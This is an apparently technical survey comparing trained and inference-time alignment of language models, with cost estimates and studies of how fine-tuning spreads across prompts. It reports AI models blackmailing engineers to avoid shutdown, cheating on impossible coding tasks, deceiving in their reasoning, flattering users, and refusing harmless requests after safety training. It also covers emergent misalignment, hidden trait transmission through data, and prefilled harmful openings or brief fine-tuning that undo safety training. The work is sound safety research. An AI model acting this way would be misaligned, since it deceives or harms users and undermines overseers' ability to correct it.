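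*Alignment-Aware Decoding* compares trained and per-query alignment using the same preference data. Its decoder uses a DPO model and the model that DPO started from. Among tokens with reasonably high probability under the DPO model, it picks the one whose probability DPO raised by the largest factor. Across six datasets and four Llama and Qwen models, its replies beat the DPO model's ordinary output in 60% to 99% of comparisons, according to a separate reward model. They also beat best-of-2, which takes a similar amount of computation, in 59% to 95% of comparisons.

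However, DPO had sometimes changed the model very little. On the UltraFeedback dataset, it raised a Llama model's average reward from 0.58 to 0.68, and the decoder then raised it to 2.21. The decoder optimizes the reward that DPO learned and largely removes the constraint that keeps the model close to the reference model. A developer could also weaken that constraint by training with a smaller λ, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of weakening it from the benefit of optimizing at answer time.

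Other papers on decoding include no comparison with a trained model. In *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a small DPO-trained model proposes tokens, which a large unaligned model accepts or rejects. On Llama 3 8B, a single ordinary reply of up to 128 tokens took 6.5 seconds and scored 5.63 on a separate reward model. Best-of-10 took 58.0 seconds and scored 6.37, and the new method took 10.7 seconds and scored 6.14. The paper's stated aim is to reproduce the target distribution of RLHF without training the large model, but its table has no results for a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B.

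### Guidance from a smaller aligned model

If an aligned model is already available, it can guide an unaligned one without any reward model, and a little guidance may have a large effect. Zhang and colleagues generated AIME answers with Qwen3-4B but substituted the preferred token of a GRPO-trained version of the same model wherever the two models' first choices differed. This affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90% of the gain from training. But a developer who already has the trained version can simply use it.

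Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *To Intervene or Not*, tested the more useful case, in which a small aligned model guides a large unaligned one. They used an existing method called NUDGING, in which the small model supplies the next token whenever the large model gives no token a probability of at least 0.4. The guides had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and the large models 8 or 9 billion. These are accuracies on 100 school mathematics problems:

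| Guide and large model | Large model alone | With guidance | Fine-tuned large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen guiding Llama | 11% | 27% | 87% |
| Gemma guiding Llama | 11% | 59% | 87% |
| Llama guiding Llama | 11% | 58% | 87% |
| Qwen guiding Gemma | 32% | 54% | 86% |
| Llama guiding Gemma | 32% | 67% | 86% |
| Gemma guiding Gemma | 32% | 66% | 86% |

Guidance helped every pair in this table, but no pair came close to the fine-tuned model. On other tasks, guidance often lowered performance. On TruthfulQA, the unaligned Gemma model scored 58% on its own, between 40% and 47% with the three guides, and 67% after fine-tuning. When a small Qwen model guided a larger one, performance fell on all six benchmarks in the study. The guides and the fine-tuned models did not share a reward signal, since each had gone through its own maker's alignment training.

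Pairs in which the guide intervened more often tended to do worse, especially above about 20% of tokens. Gan and colleagues suggest that the small model is often unreliable where the large one is unsure, and that each bad token leads to more uncertainty and more interventions. The frequency of intervention doesn't seem to be the cause, because stopping all guidance once it reached 15% of tokens made results worse. Their method, BlendIn, averages the two models' probabilities and gives more weight to the more confident model. On the full test sets it improved on NUDGING by at most two points, and they concede that such methods can't yet replace fine-tuning.

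The safety results are hard to use. Llama guiding Gemma scored 10% on a sample of 100 prompts from XSTest, which checks for unsafe answers and needless refusals, but 90% on the full set. With a gap that large, the sample can't be used to rank the methods.

### Agents with closed weights

Companies sell access to many of the strongest models without releasing the weights, so customers can't run their own reinforcement learning on them. In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) approximate the same target with sequential Monte Carlo. The particles are an agent's N parallel attempts at a task, and a program resamples them at only one or two fixed steps. A small value model, trained on about 1,100 earlier attempts in the science task below, estimates how each attempt will turn out. The program needs only the agent's actions, not their probabilities.

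The comparison with GRPO used SciWorld, a text simulator in which agents carry out elementary science experiments. Both methods learned from the same reward, the simulator's score.

| Policy | Method | Score | Training cost | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO, one attempt | 0.182 | $395 | $5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO, best of 20 | 0.187 | $395 | $50 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Agentic Monte Carlo, N = 5 | 0.133 | $148 | $47 |
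| Qwen2.5-3B | Agentic Monte Carlo, N = 20 | 0.216 | $148 | $211 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO, one attempt | 0.183 | $703 | $11 |
| GPT-5.1 | Agentic Monte Carlo, N = 5 | 0.518 | $138 | $58 |

With the same 3-billion-parameter policy, the sampler lost to GRPO with 5 attempts and won with 20. It also cost less in total, at $358 against $445 for GRPO with best-of-20, but only if the test is run once. A second run would bring the sampler's total to $569 and GRPO's to $495.

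The last row mainly shows the value of a stronger model. The result also depends on the scoring, because Hwang and colleagues report only the attempt that the simulator scored highest. GPT-5.1 scored 0.090 with one attempt, 0.533 with the best of 15, and 0.597 with Agentic Monte Carlo at N = 15. Most of the gain therefore comes from using a perfect scorer to choose among finished attempts. A shopping agent can't always undo a wrong purchase and go back to the best of its 15 attempts.

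Steering by a value model can lower scores when the policy is already good. On TextCraft, a crafting game, GPT-5.1 scored 0.889 with best-of-15 and 0.790 with Agentic Monte Carlo. Hwang and colleagues think the value model was trained on too few varied attempts and sometimes discarded promising ones.

### A safety limit

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* compares trained and per-query alignment when replies have to be both helpful and harmless. Its method scores helpfulness with a reward model r and harm with a cost model c, then ranks replies by r − μ·c, where μ is the weight on harm. Raising μ never increases the average harm score of the target distribution, so a binary search on a small set of calibration prompts can find the value at which that average meets a chosen limit.

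Best-of-N with this combined score performed best among the per-query methods and came close to the fine-tuned models. The theory behind the calibrated weight covers only complete replies, so the weight is a heuristic for decoders that adjust each token.

The limit applies to the average score. If a harmful reply scores 1 and a harmless one 0, a limit of 0.01 allows one harmful reply in a hundred, and the harmful replies could all be answers to the same kind of question. Best-of-N also only roughly follows the target distribution for which the guarantee holds.

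### Average quality, worst cases and shifted prompts

Well-trained policies have usually produced better outputs on average than per-query methods that rely on a weaker signal, such as the model's own probabilities or a small guide model. When the signals were closer in strength, as in comparisons of DPO with the best token-level decoders or GRPO with Agentic Monte Carlo, the per-query methods sometimes did better.

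These tests offer very little evidence about worst cases. If a model gives a dangerous reply once in a thousand prompts, a test with 300 prompts has a 74% chance of containing none. If all 300 replies were harmless, that would show only, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1%. To compare the methods on rare failures, developers would need to run thousands of prompts chosen to provoke such failures and count how many each method produces.

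The evidence on shifted prompts is uneven. Karan and Du tested GRPO models trained on mathematics on programming, which was new to them, but power sampling has no training domain and so faced no such shift. Methods that rely on a learned scorer can face one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small model aligned for one task may not guide well on another, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* warns that the weight it gives to harm may be wrong if users' prompts differ from the calibration set. A fair test would use prompts unlike any that the policy, reward model or value model had learned from, so that the scorer is outside its training domain as well as the policy.

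### The missing control

Most of these experiments do not compare trained and per-query alignment using the same reward model, the same data and equal total compute. In such a comparison, developers would train a copy of a reference model against a reward model, and use the same reward model to guide sampling from the original. They would set both methods to the same λ, or at least compare them over a range of strengths, and have a separate judge grade the replies. The summarization experiments of Amini and colleagues, which compared best-of-N with students trained on the same reward model, come closer to this than most of the tests above.

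The hardest part of a head-to-head test is giving both methods equal compute, because the total depends on how many queries the model will answer. Per-query methods can also require training. Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), who steer replies by importance sampling, point out that the activation-editing method RE-Control needed 349,000 prompts to collect training data for its value function. A fair comparison would count the compute used for that preparation, for training the policy and for every discarded draft, and would report results for several numbers of queries.

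## How a change to the weights affects other prompts

Training a model on one prompt changes its replies to others, because the same weights produce all of them. A trained policy can therefore apply a value to prompts its developers never thought of, but it can also develop faults on prompts unrelated to the training. Best-of-N has neither effect, because it draws and scores replies without changing the weights.

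### How an update spreads

Suppose a training step moves the weights a small distance η in the direction that makes reply y to prompt x more probable. The log-probability of some other reply y′ to some other prompt x′ then changes by approximately

η · [∇log π(y|x) · ∇log π(y′|x′)]

The bracket is the inner product of two gradients. Each gradient lists the effect of every weight on the log-probability of one reply. The inner product is positive if the two replies depend on the same weights in the same way, negative if they depend on them in opposite ways, and zero if they depend on no weights in common.

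In a small version of the dog-food example, suppose the policy answers "Yes" with probability σ(a + b) for carrots and σ(a + c) for some other food. The weight a applies to every food, while b and c each apply to only one. If all three weights start at zero, the policy answers "Yes" half the time for every food. One step of size 1 towards "Yes" for carrots adds 0.5 to both a and b, which raises the probability of "Yes" to 73% for carrots and 62% for every other food. This improves the policy's answers about blueberries, which are safe for dogs, without training on them, but it also makes a dangerous answer about grapes more likely.

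The same coupling exists between two replies to one prompt. DPO raises the preferred reply's probability relative to the rejected one's, so each update moves the weights along g⁺ − g⁻, the gradient of the preferred reply's log-probability minus that of the rejected one's. The preferred reply's log-probability changes in proportion to |g⁺|² − g⁺·g⁻, which is negative when the two gradients point in similar directions and g⁻ is sufficiently larger. Training can then lower the probability of both replies, with the rejected one's falling faster. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) call this gradient entanglement in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*.

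In a large network, nobody can directly see which weights two prompts share, but activations give some indication. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) fine-tuned models on narrow tasks and compared activations before and after. The shifts on training prompts and unrelated test prompts had moderate to high overlap.

### Values that reach new prompts

OpenAI has published the most extensive test of beneficial transfer. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement-learning data with synthetic conversations. Training on these conversations rewarded fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in twelve fields including health, law and business. A baseline model was trained for the same amount on only the usual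 data. On 53 independently built tests of alignment and benefit to users, the model trained on the synthetic conversations did better than the baseline on 44, with an average improvement of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines.

That model had seen many fields, so Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another whose 5% came from health conversations only. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests outside health. These are some of the scores, where 1 is best:

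| Test | Baseline | Trained on health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Not deceiving in its written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Alignment questions | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 (not significant) |

Another model, trained without any health or science conversations, improved on health tests by about as much as the one trained on every field. This is strong evidence that training can teach something more general than how to behave in one field. But this training doesn't guarantee good behaviour on an untested problem. Across OpenAI's recent models, Jagadeesh and colleagues found an average rank correlation of only 0.107 between alignment tests.

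Earlier training also affects what carries over to other prompts. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about the values their developers intended, before the usual alignment training. Two models then given the same alignment training could end up with different values, depending on the documents. The method also substantially reduced agentic misalignment. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an example of such misalignment, in which models in fictional dilemmas blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown.

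Good and bad effects can appear in the same model. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained models to follow written rules of character and then gave them 313 harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. No model answered more than 1.4% of them, so the refusals carried over to an unfamiliar format. But on open-ended questions, between 15% and 40.5% of the trained models' answers were subtly misaligned, compared with 1% for the ordinary model gpt-oss-20b.

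### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026) report the best-known case of harmful transfer. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, but it also gave violent advice, praised Nazi ideology and asserted that AI should enslave humans. On eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. GPT-4.1 reached about 50% after similar training. The researchers had first reported this effect in 2025 and named it emergent misalignment.

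Training on secure code didn't cause the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model picks up the apparent intent behind the examples, which is to harm users secretly. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) produced the effect with wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. The study also found that the narrow training strengthened an internal feature, a "toxic persona", which then became active on unrelated prompts. Such a feature would correspond to the shared weight a in the dog-food example.

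Later studies found that the effect varies greatly between models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the original team chose its eight questions after seeing interesting answers to them. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6% instead of 20%. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and tested them with 240 unfinished sentences. Only the two largest instruction-tuned models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, became misaligned both times.

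Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out test questions from the same field as the training data. Each score is the increase in bad behaviour as a share of the largest possible increase, so a rise from 20% to 60% of answers scores 0.5. Six of the eight models are shown here.

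| Model | Average of all behaviours | Deception | Agreeing with users' errors | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | −6.7 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.223 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | −5.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | +0.2 |

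Size doesn't predict these scores, although it did in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments. Some of Ministral's increase may reflect lost ability, because a model that has forgotten a fact can appear to be lying about it. Qwen3.8 may also have been immune because the fine-tuning used small sets of added weights, which changed the attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers due to the model's unusual design.

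Domingues and colleagues also found that the original eight questions miss much of the misalignment. Training on insecure code gave a misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions, averaged over the eight models, but raised discrimination by 0.18. Training on wrong mathematics also gave a rate of 0.00 but raised deception by 0.31.

Researchers disagree about whether stopping training early prevents the misalignment. Among the models that became misaligned in Schreiber and Goldstein's study, misalignment appeared after the model had learned 93% of the coding task on average. Betley and colleagues followed a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and concluded that the task and the misalignment were too intertwined for early stopping to be a simple remedy. The findings may differ partly because the two groups measured misalignment differently. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as safe until it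 was significantly worse than one trained on secure code, so a model with a small increase in misalignment could still count as safe. Betley and colleagues also tracked the probabilities of misaligned answers, which can rise before such answers appear in a sample.

Diluting the bad examples with good ones may only hide the effect. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) mixed insecure code with helpful and harmless conversations. DeepSeek-V3.1 looked aligned on the standard questions at every proportion, but it still gave misaligned answers when a system prompt mentioned coding, and did so more often as the share of insecure code grew. Developers who fine-tune a model therefore need to test it both on ordinary questions and on unrelated questions that resemble the training data in format.

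Filtering the training data isn't a complete solution either. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned GPT-4.1 write sequences of numbers and removed any that contained numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still make a model misaligned. A student distilled from a prompted or searched model may likewise acquire traits that nobody meant to teach it.

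### Lost abilities and unnecessary refusals

Ordinary alignment training has milder side effects. For example, models trained to refuse harmful requests often get worse at reasoning, which is known as the safety tax. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of teaching refusals to five reasoning models. ThinkSafe fine-tunes a model on safe replies that it wrote earlier with a safety instruction. In OPSA, the paper's own method, the model writes new replies without the instruction during training, and a frozen copy that has the instruction supplies better probabilities for each next token. The table gives average scores on mathematics, science and programming.

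| Model | Before | After ThinkSafe | After OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.7 | 44.3 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.4 | 67.8 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0 | 83.3 | 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 61.2 | 57.6 | 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 73.0 | 71.1 | 71.8 |

ThinkSafe lowered capability scores by 3.5 points on average and OPSA by only 0.4, while OPSA also gave better safety scores on all five models. Much of the capability loss therefore comes from the training method. But after OPSA training, Qwen3-1.7B refused 21% of the harmless requests in one test, up from none before.

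Training a model to use a particular tone can also make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote ordinary replies in a warmer style, keeping the content the same as far as possible, and fine-tuned five models on them. The chance of a wrong answer to factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11.9 when the user mentioned feeling sad. Training on replies rewritten in a cold style did not have this effect, so fine-tuning in general was not the cause. Standard tests of knowledge and mathematics mostly did not detect the loss of accuracy.

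Telling the model to be warm in a system prompt caused similar errors, but they were smaller and less consistent. This suggests that leaving the weights unchanged isn't enough to avoid the trade-off between warmth and accuracy. Best-of-N with a scorer that gives warm replies higher scores could have the same problem if the warmest drafts tend to be the least accurate. The developer could, however, switch that scorer off for medical questions.

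### Safety training that fades after the first tokens

A half-written reply is a kind of prompt too, because the model computes each new token from all the text so far. Safe behaviour at the start of a reply doesn't necessarily carry over to later positions. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) measured how far the aligned versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B diverged from their base models at each token of harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. The KL divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

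A few opening tokens are enough to make a model look safe. The unaligned Llama model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers made each reply begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". When they instead began the aligned models' replies with tokens from a harmful answer, the share of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50% as they added more tokens. The training was also easy to undo. Six steps of fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the aligned Llama model's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were again in the first tokens.

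Qi and colleagues attribute this to training that leaves out replies that begin harmfully and then refuse. People who write example replies don't start to explain how to build a bomb and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely writes a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes how it continues one.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds an explanation based on gradients. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, training pushes up that token's score with a strength of 1 − p. The first token of a refusal might have a probability of 0.01, so it gets a push of 0.99. Once the reply has begun "I cannot", even an unaligned model expects the rest of a refusal, so a later token with a probability of 0.95 gets a push of only 0.05. The paper's proof assumes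 that later tokens are almost certain. In its measurements on two Llama models, however, the average probability levelled off at around 0.5, which would still give later tokens an average push of about 0.5, so the effect is probably only part of the explanation.

Safety trained into the weights doesn't have to be shallow. Qi and colleagues deepened it by training on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. Fu and colleagues gave their models 159 harmful tasks with an unsafe opening already in place, and after OPSA the 1.7- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen models never continued it harmfully. But an attack that kept rewriting the prompt still succeeded 17% and 13% of the time, respectively. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety before they answer, reports that they diverge strongly from the base model throughout replies to unsafe prompts but only slightly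 on general prompts.

A reward model reads the whole reply, so best-of-N can penalize harm wherever it occurs. But if an attacker supplies a harmful opening, every draft will contain it, and the program needs a rule for rejecting them all. The model's own activations may provide a warning. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of a reply. The activations at those markers clearly separated harmful from harmless text, and the separation grew clearer as the reply got longer. The activations can therefore indicate that a reply is harmful even when the model continues writing it.

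### Whether judging generalizes better than writing

Per-query alignment is still partly subject to these spreading effects, because a learned reward model or value model also shares its weights across prompts. Training it on new comparisons about one topic can change its scores on another. How per-query alignment compares with amortized alignment therefore depends partly on whether a network learns to judge replies more reliably than to write them.

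A general reason to expect this is the generation-verification gap. Checking a completed Sudoku is much easier than solving one, and computer scientists believe many other problems have the same asymmetry. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* uses this gap to explain a puzzle about preference training. A reward model can't contain information absent from the human comparisons and the starting model. The paper proves that if reward models and policies can represent the same functions, and training finds the optimum, then learning a reward model first gives the same policy as DPO.

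In practice the reward model helped. The experiments trained 1.4-billion-parameter models to summarize Reddit posts and used GPT-4o to compare the results with human summaries. After DPO on the human comparisons, GPT-4o preferred the model's summary 49.7% of the time, or 52.2% after a second pass through the data. The other method trained a reward model on the same comparisons, used it to rank 25 new summaries of each post, and ran DPO on the best and worst. This raised the rate to 56.1%, or 59.3% when training started from the DPO model.

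The paper's explanation is that judging text well is a simpler function than writing it well, and networks learn simpler functions from less data. Reinforcement learning then has to consider only policies that are best for some simple reward, rather than all possible policies. Several results fit this explanation. In best-of-N, a reward model much smaller than the policy chose summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy. An ordinary reward model also predicted held-out human choices better than a DPO model used as a scorer (0.593 against 0.526), and it picked better summaries from samples unlike its training data.

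The advantage nearly disappeared when judging was no easier than writing. With summaries of only two words, the extra round with a reward model raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. The extra round didn't help when summaries were scored by their overlap with a hidden reference summary, because a judge would need to know the reference and could then copy it. Alignment probably includes both kinds of task. Recognising a polite reply is easier than writing one, but judging whether medical advice suits a patient may take as much knowledge as giving it. According to the paper, neither policies nor reward models generalize very well far from their training data.

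The gap is a reason to learn a reward model, but RLHF does that too, and the gains in these experiments came from trained policies. Per-query alignment also applies the reward model to the user's actual prompt, while RLHF applies it only to training prompts. This helps if the reward model is still reliable on the user's prompt, and otherwise risks reward hacking.

The judge's scores don't need to be very precise if they are only used to pick the best reply. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that the expected loss from always giving the reply with the highest learned reward falls exponentially as data accumulate, even while the probabilities of the other replies are still inaccurate. The proof requires the best reply to lead by at least a fixed margin under every reward model that could fit the data. Many open-ended questions won't meet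 that condition because they have several almost equally good replies, but choosing the wrong one of those makes little difference.

### Direct and amortized optimizers

Some alignment researchers draw a broader conclusion about safety from the distinction between the two routes. They call a system a direct optimizer if it searches for the action that best meets an objective in each new situation, as a chess program does when it explores possible moves. An amortized optimizer instead applies a mapping it has learned. The chess program needs only the rules and a lot of computation, whereas a network that plays by pattern recognition has to learn from millions of games.

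The argument is that direct and amortized optimizers respond differently to more computation. A direct optimizer finds better solutions to its objective, and these may look nothing like its earlier behaviour, so its safety depends almost entirely on the objective. An amortized optimizer gets closer to the distribution of solutions in its training data. If that distribution gives unsafe actions little probability, the system should become safer as it improves, and the main remaining danger is that it generalizes wrongly to new situations. Its developers can also influence it by choosing the data. Proponents of this view consider amortized systems safer, but they expect advanced AI to combine both types, as people do when they act mostly from habit and plan when a problem is new.

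Critics object that a trained network may itself search. The argument's proponents agree that this is possible but think it is difficult within a single pass, which has a fixed number of steps and cannot branch and backtrack. The critics answer that nobody knows what architecture search requires, and that language models already imitate people who plan and pursue goals well enough to suggest something like search. The limit on a single pass also matters less when a model writes out its reasoning, because each token becomes input for the next pass. A model that writes thousands of tokens before answering can propose, test and reject ideas without any change to its weights.

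Critics also object that learning a distribution isn't safe in itself. A distribution can include any behaviour, even a dangerous plan, so the argument moves the difficulty from the objective to the data. They also expect developers to build systems that search more, because those systems are more useful.

Emergent misalignment is a further problem for the claim that amortized systems stay near their training data. Nothing in the 6,000 coding examples mentioned enslaving humans. The behaviour could still count as near the training data if that includes the web text used in pretraining, which contains plenty of villains, but then so would almost anything people have written, and the claim would offer little reassurance.

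The warning about direct optimizers applies only partly to the per-query methods used on language models, because λ or N limits how far many of them can move from the reference model. Unlimited divergence is a danger in searches without such a limit, such as an agent's search through long plans for the one its value model scores highest.

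## The cost of training, of answering, and of changing the values

A trained policy and a sampler may give equally good replies and still differ greatly in cost, because the developer pays for training once and for sampling on every query. Let T be the cost of training, and let s be the extra cost of steering one reply instead of simply generating it. After n queries, steering has cost n·s, so training is cheaper once

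n > T/s

Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, derive a rule of this form for pretraining. A developer can train a small model on extra text until it matches a larger one, and recovers the extra cost after enough queries because the small model is cheaper to run. Their example, Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter, whereas a common figure is about 20 when only the cost of training matters. *Inference-Time Distillation* (2025) uses the same division to calculate when the savings from a cheaper agent cover the cost of the teacher demonstrations it relies on.

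The rule assumes that both methods reach the same quality, which few of the head-to-head tests found.

### A worked example

The developer of a model with 8 billion parameters could, for example, either run DPO on 60,000 pairs of 500-token replies or use best-of-16 with a reward model of the same size. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) uses the standard approximation of 6 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token in training, and 2 for each token that a model reads or writes afterwards.

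| Step | Tokens | Operations per parameter | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO: update the policy | 60 million | 6 | 2.9×10^18 |
| DPO: run the reference model on the same replies | 60 million | 2 | 1.0×10^18 |
| **Training, once** | | | **3.8×10^18** |
| Best-of-16: write 15 extra replies | 7,500 | 2 | 1.2×10^14 |
| Best-of-16: score all 16 replies | 8,000 | 2 | 1.3×10^14 |
| **Extra cost of each query** | | | **2.5×10^14** |

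Dividing the first total by the second gives a break-even point of about 15,500 queries. Model size and reply length cancel out if they are the same on both sides, leaving a break-even point of 8M/(2N − 1), where M is the number of training pairs and N is the number of draws.

Training on the results of search takes more queries to break even, because the developer first has to run the search on every training prompt. Fine-tuning on the best of 16 replies to each of 60,000 prompts breaks even at about 68,000 queries.

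### What the example leaves out

The figure of 15,500 is easy to move by a factor of ten in either direction.

| Change to the example | Break-even point, in queries |
|---|---|
| Best-of-4 instead of best-of-16 | 69,000 |
| Best-of-64 | 3,800 |
| Reward model a tenth of the size | 29,000 |
| Include the cost of training the reward model | 3,900 |
| Prompts of 2,000 tokens, which the reward model reads once per query | 69,000 |
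| Prompts of 2,000 tokens, which the reward model reads again for every draft | 25,000 |
| Ten training runs for every one that succeeds | 155,000 |
| Generation costs five times as much per operation as training | 5,300 |

Including the compute used to train the reward model shifts the comparison strongly in favour of DPO. Training the reward model on the same 60,000 pairs takes 2.9×10^18 operations, three quarters as many as DPO itself, so the sampler starts with a much smaller advantage. A developer who already has a suitable reward model can ignore this row.

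Long prompts mostly favour the sampler, because it can process the prompt once and reuse the result for all its drafts, while an ordinary DPO run processes the prompt twice per pair, once with each reply. The cost formula in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) counts the prompt once and multiplies only the generated tokens by the number of drafts. The sampler's advantage shrinks if the reward model must process the whole prompt again with each draft.

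Failed training runs also give the sampler a cost advantage. Developers seldom get the training settings right on the first attempt, and they have to test each candidate model before releasing it. A sampler needs tuning too, but changing N or λ doesn't require a new training run.

The last row of the table reflects the difference between the number of operations and what it costs to run them. To write one token, a chip has to read every weight from memory, which is about 16 gigabytes for this model at two bytes per weight. At 3 terabytes per second, this takes about 5 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes less than 0.02 milliseconds on a chip that can do 10^15 operations per second. The chip's arithmetic units are therefore idle nearly all the time unless it writes many replies at once. Writing 15 extra drafts at the same time adds almost no expense on a quiet server, but on a busy one it takes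 capacity from other users. Training makes better use of the chip because it processes all the tokens of a reply together.

Zhao and Ren warn that the price depends on memory, batching and caching as well as on the operation count. *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) estimates break-even points from measured costs and likewise notes that these points move when throughput or the system's configuration changes.

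Fixed steering also requires computation on each query. A system prompt of 3,000 tokens adds 4.8×10^13 operations per query if the model processes it afresh each time, so DPO would take less total computation after 80,000 queries. Providers can avoid most of this computation by storing the processed prompt and reusing it across conversations. A steering vector adds almost no computation, so saving computation is hardly ever a reason to replace one with training.

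Developers usually have to choose before they know how many queries they will get. Zhao and Ren distinguish the expected saving from training, which depends only on the average number of queries, from the chance of saving anything, which depends on the whole distribution. Suppose a new product has a 90% chance of getting 5,000 queries and a 10% chance of getting 200,000. The average is 24,500, so training is cheaper on average in the original example, but there is a 90% chance that it will cost more.

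### How long the user waits

The user's waiting time, or latency, depends on how many steps have to happen one after another, so the total number of operations is a poor guide to it. Best-of-16 takes 32 times as much computation as an ordinary reply in the example, but with enough hardware all 16 drafts can be generated at the same time, and the user waits only for the longest. If replies are equally likely to have any length from 200 to 800 tokens, the longest of 16 averages about 765 tokens, against 500 for a single reply, so the wait is about 50% longer, plus the time for scoring.

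Many people would notice the wait for the first words before any other delay. A trained model can show its first words almost at once, and the user reads while it writes the rest. Best-of-16 has to finish every draft before it can show anything, which rules it out for live voice conversations. Methods that choose among tokens or short blocks can show each part once they have chosen it.

Extra hardware doesn't shorten the wait when each step depends on the one before, as in the Markov chain sampler that took 28 times as long as ordinary generation. Training can also lengthen the wait if it teaches the model to write more. The GRPO model's answers to competition problems were twice as long as the original model's. The developer should subtract the cost of those extra tokens from s when calculating the break-even point.

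### When the values change

Training saves computation only while the developer still wants the values in the weights. When the developer wants different values, they have to train again, and the count of queries restarts from zero. Training therefore reaches the break-even point only if the model answers enough queries between one change and the next.

A large provider answers an enormous number of queries between updates. In May 2025, OpenAI said that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, or one about every ten weeks. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each of them sent only one query a week, 15,500 queries would arrive in 19 seconds, and over 5 billion would arrive between updates. Even very expensive training would pay for itself at that scale.

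A clinic whose assistant answers 200 questions a day, and which revises its rules every month, serves about 6,000 queries per version. That is below the original example's break-even point of 15,500, so best-of-16 would be cheaper. The same applies to values that differ from person to person, since someone who asks 20 questions a day would take more than two years to reach 15,500. However, a personal model might need far fewer training pairs, and with 500 pairs the break-even point drops to 129 queries.

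Computation may not be the main expense of a revision. A chip that sustains 4×10^14 operations per second could finish the DPO run in under three hours, but people comparing one pair of replies per minute would need 1,000 hours to label 60,000 pairs. The developer then has to test the new model, including on subjects unrelated to the change, because training on one topic can alter replies on others.

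If a sampler's reward model learned the old values from comparisons, the developer still needs new comparisons to teach it the new ones. The sampler has a clear advantage when the developer can express the change directly, by adding a scorer, removing one or changing its weight. Dai and Du describe the target distribution for several scorers as the reference model multiplied by exp(r_k/λ_k) for each scorer k, so a new requirement adds one factor without changing the others. They draw the same contrast for robots, where a planner can account for a new obstacle by adding a term to its objective, but a policy that has amortized the planning has to be retrained.

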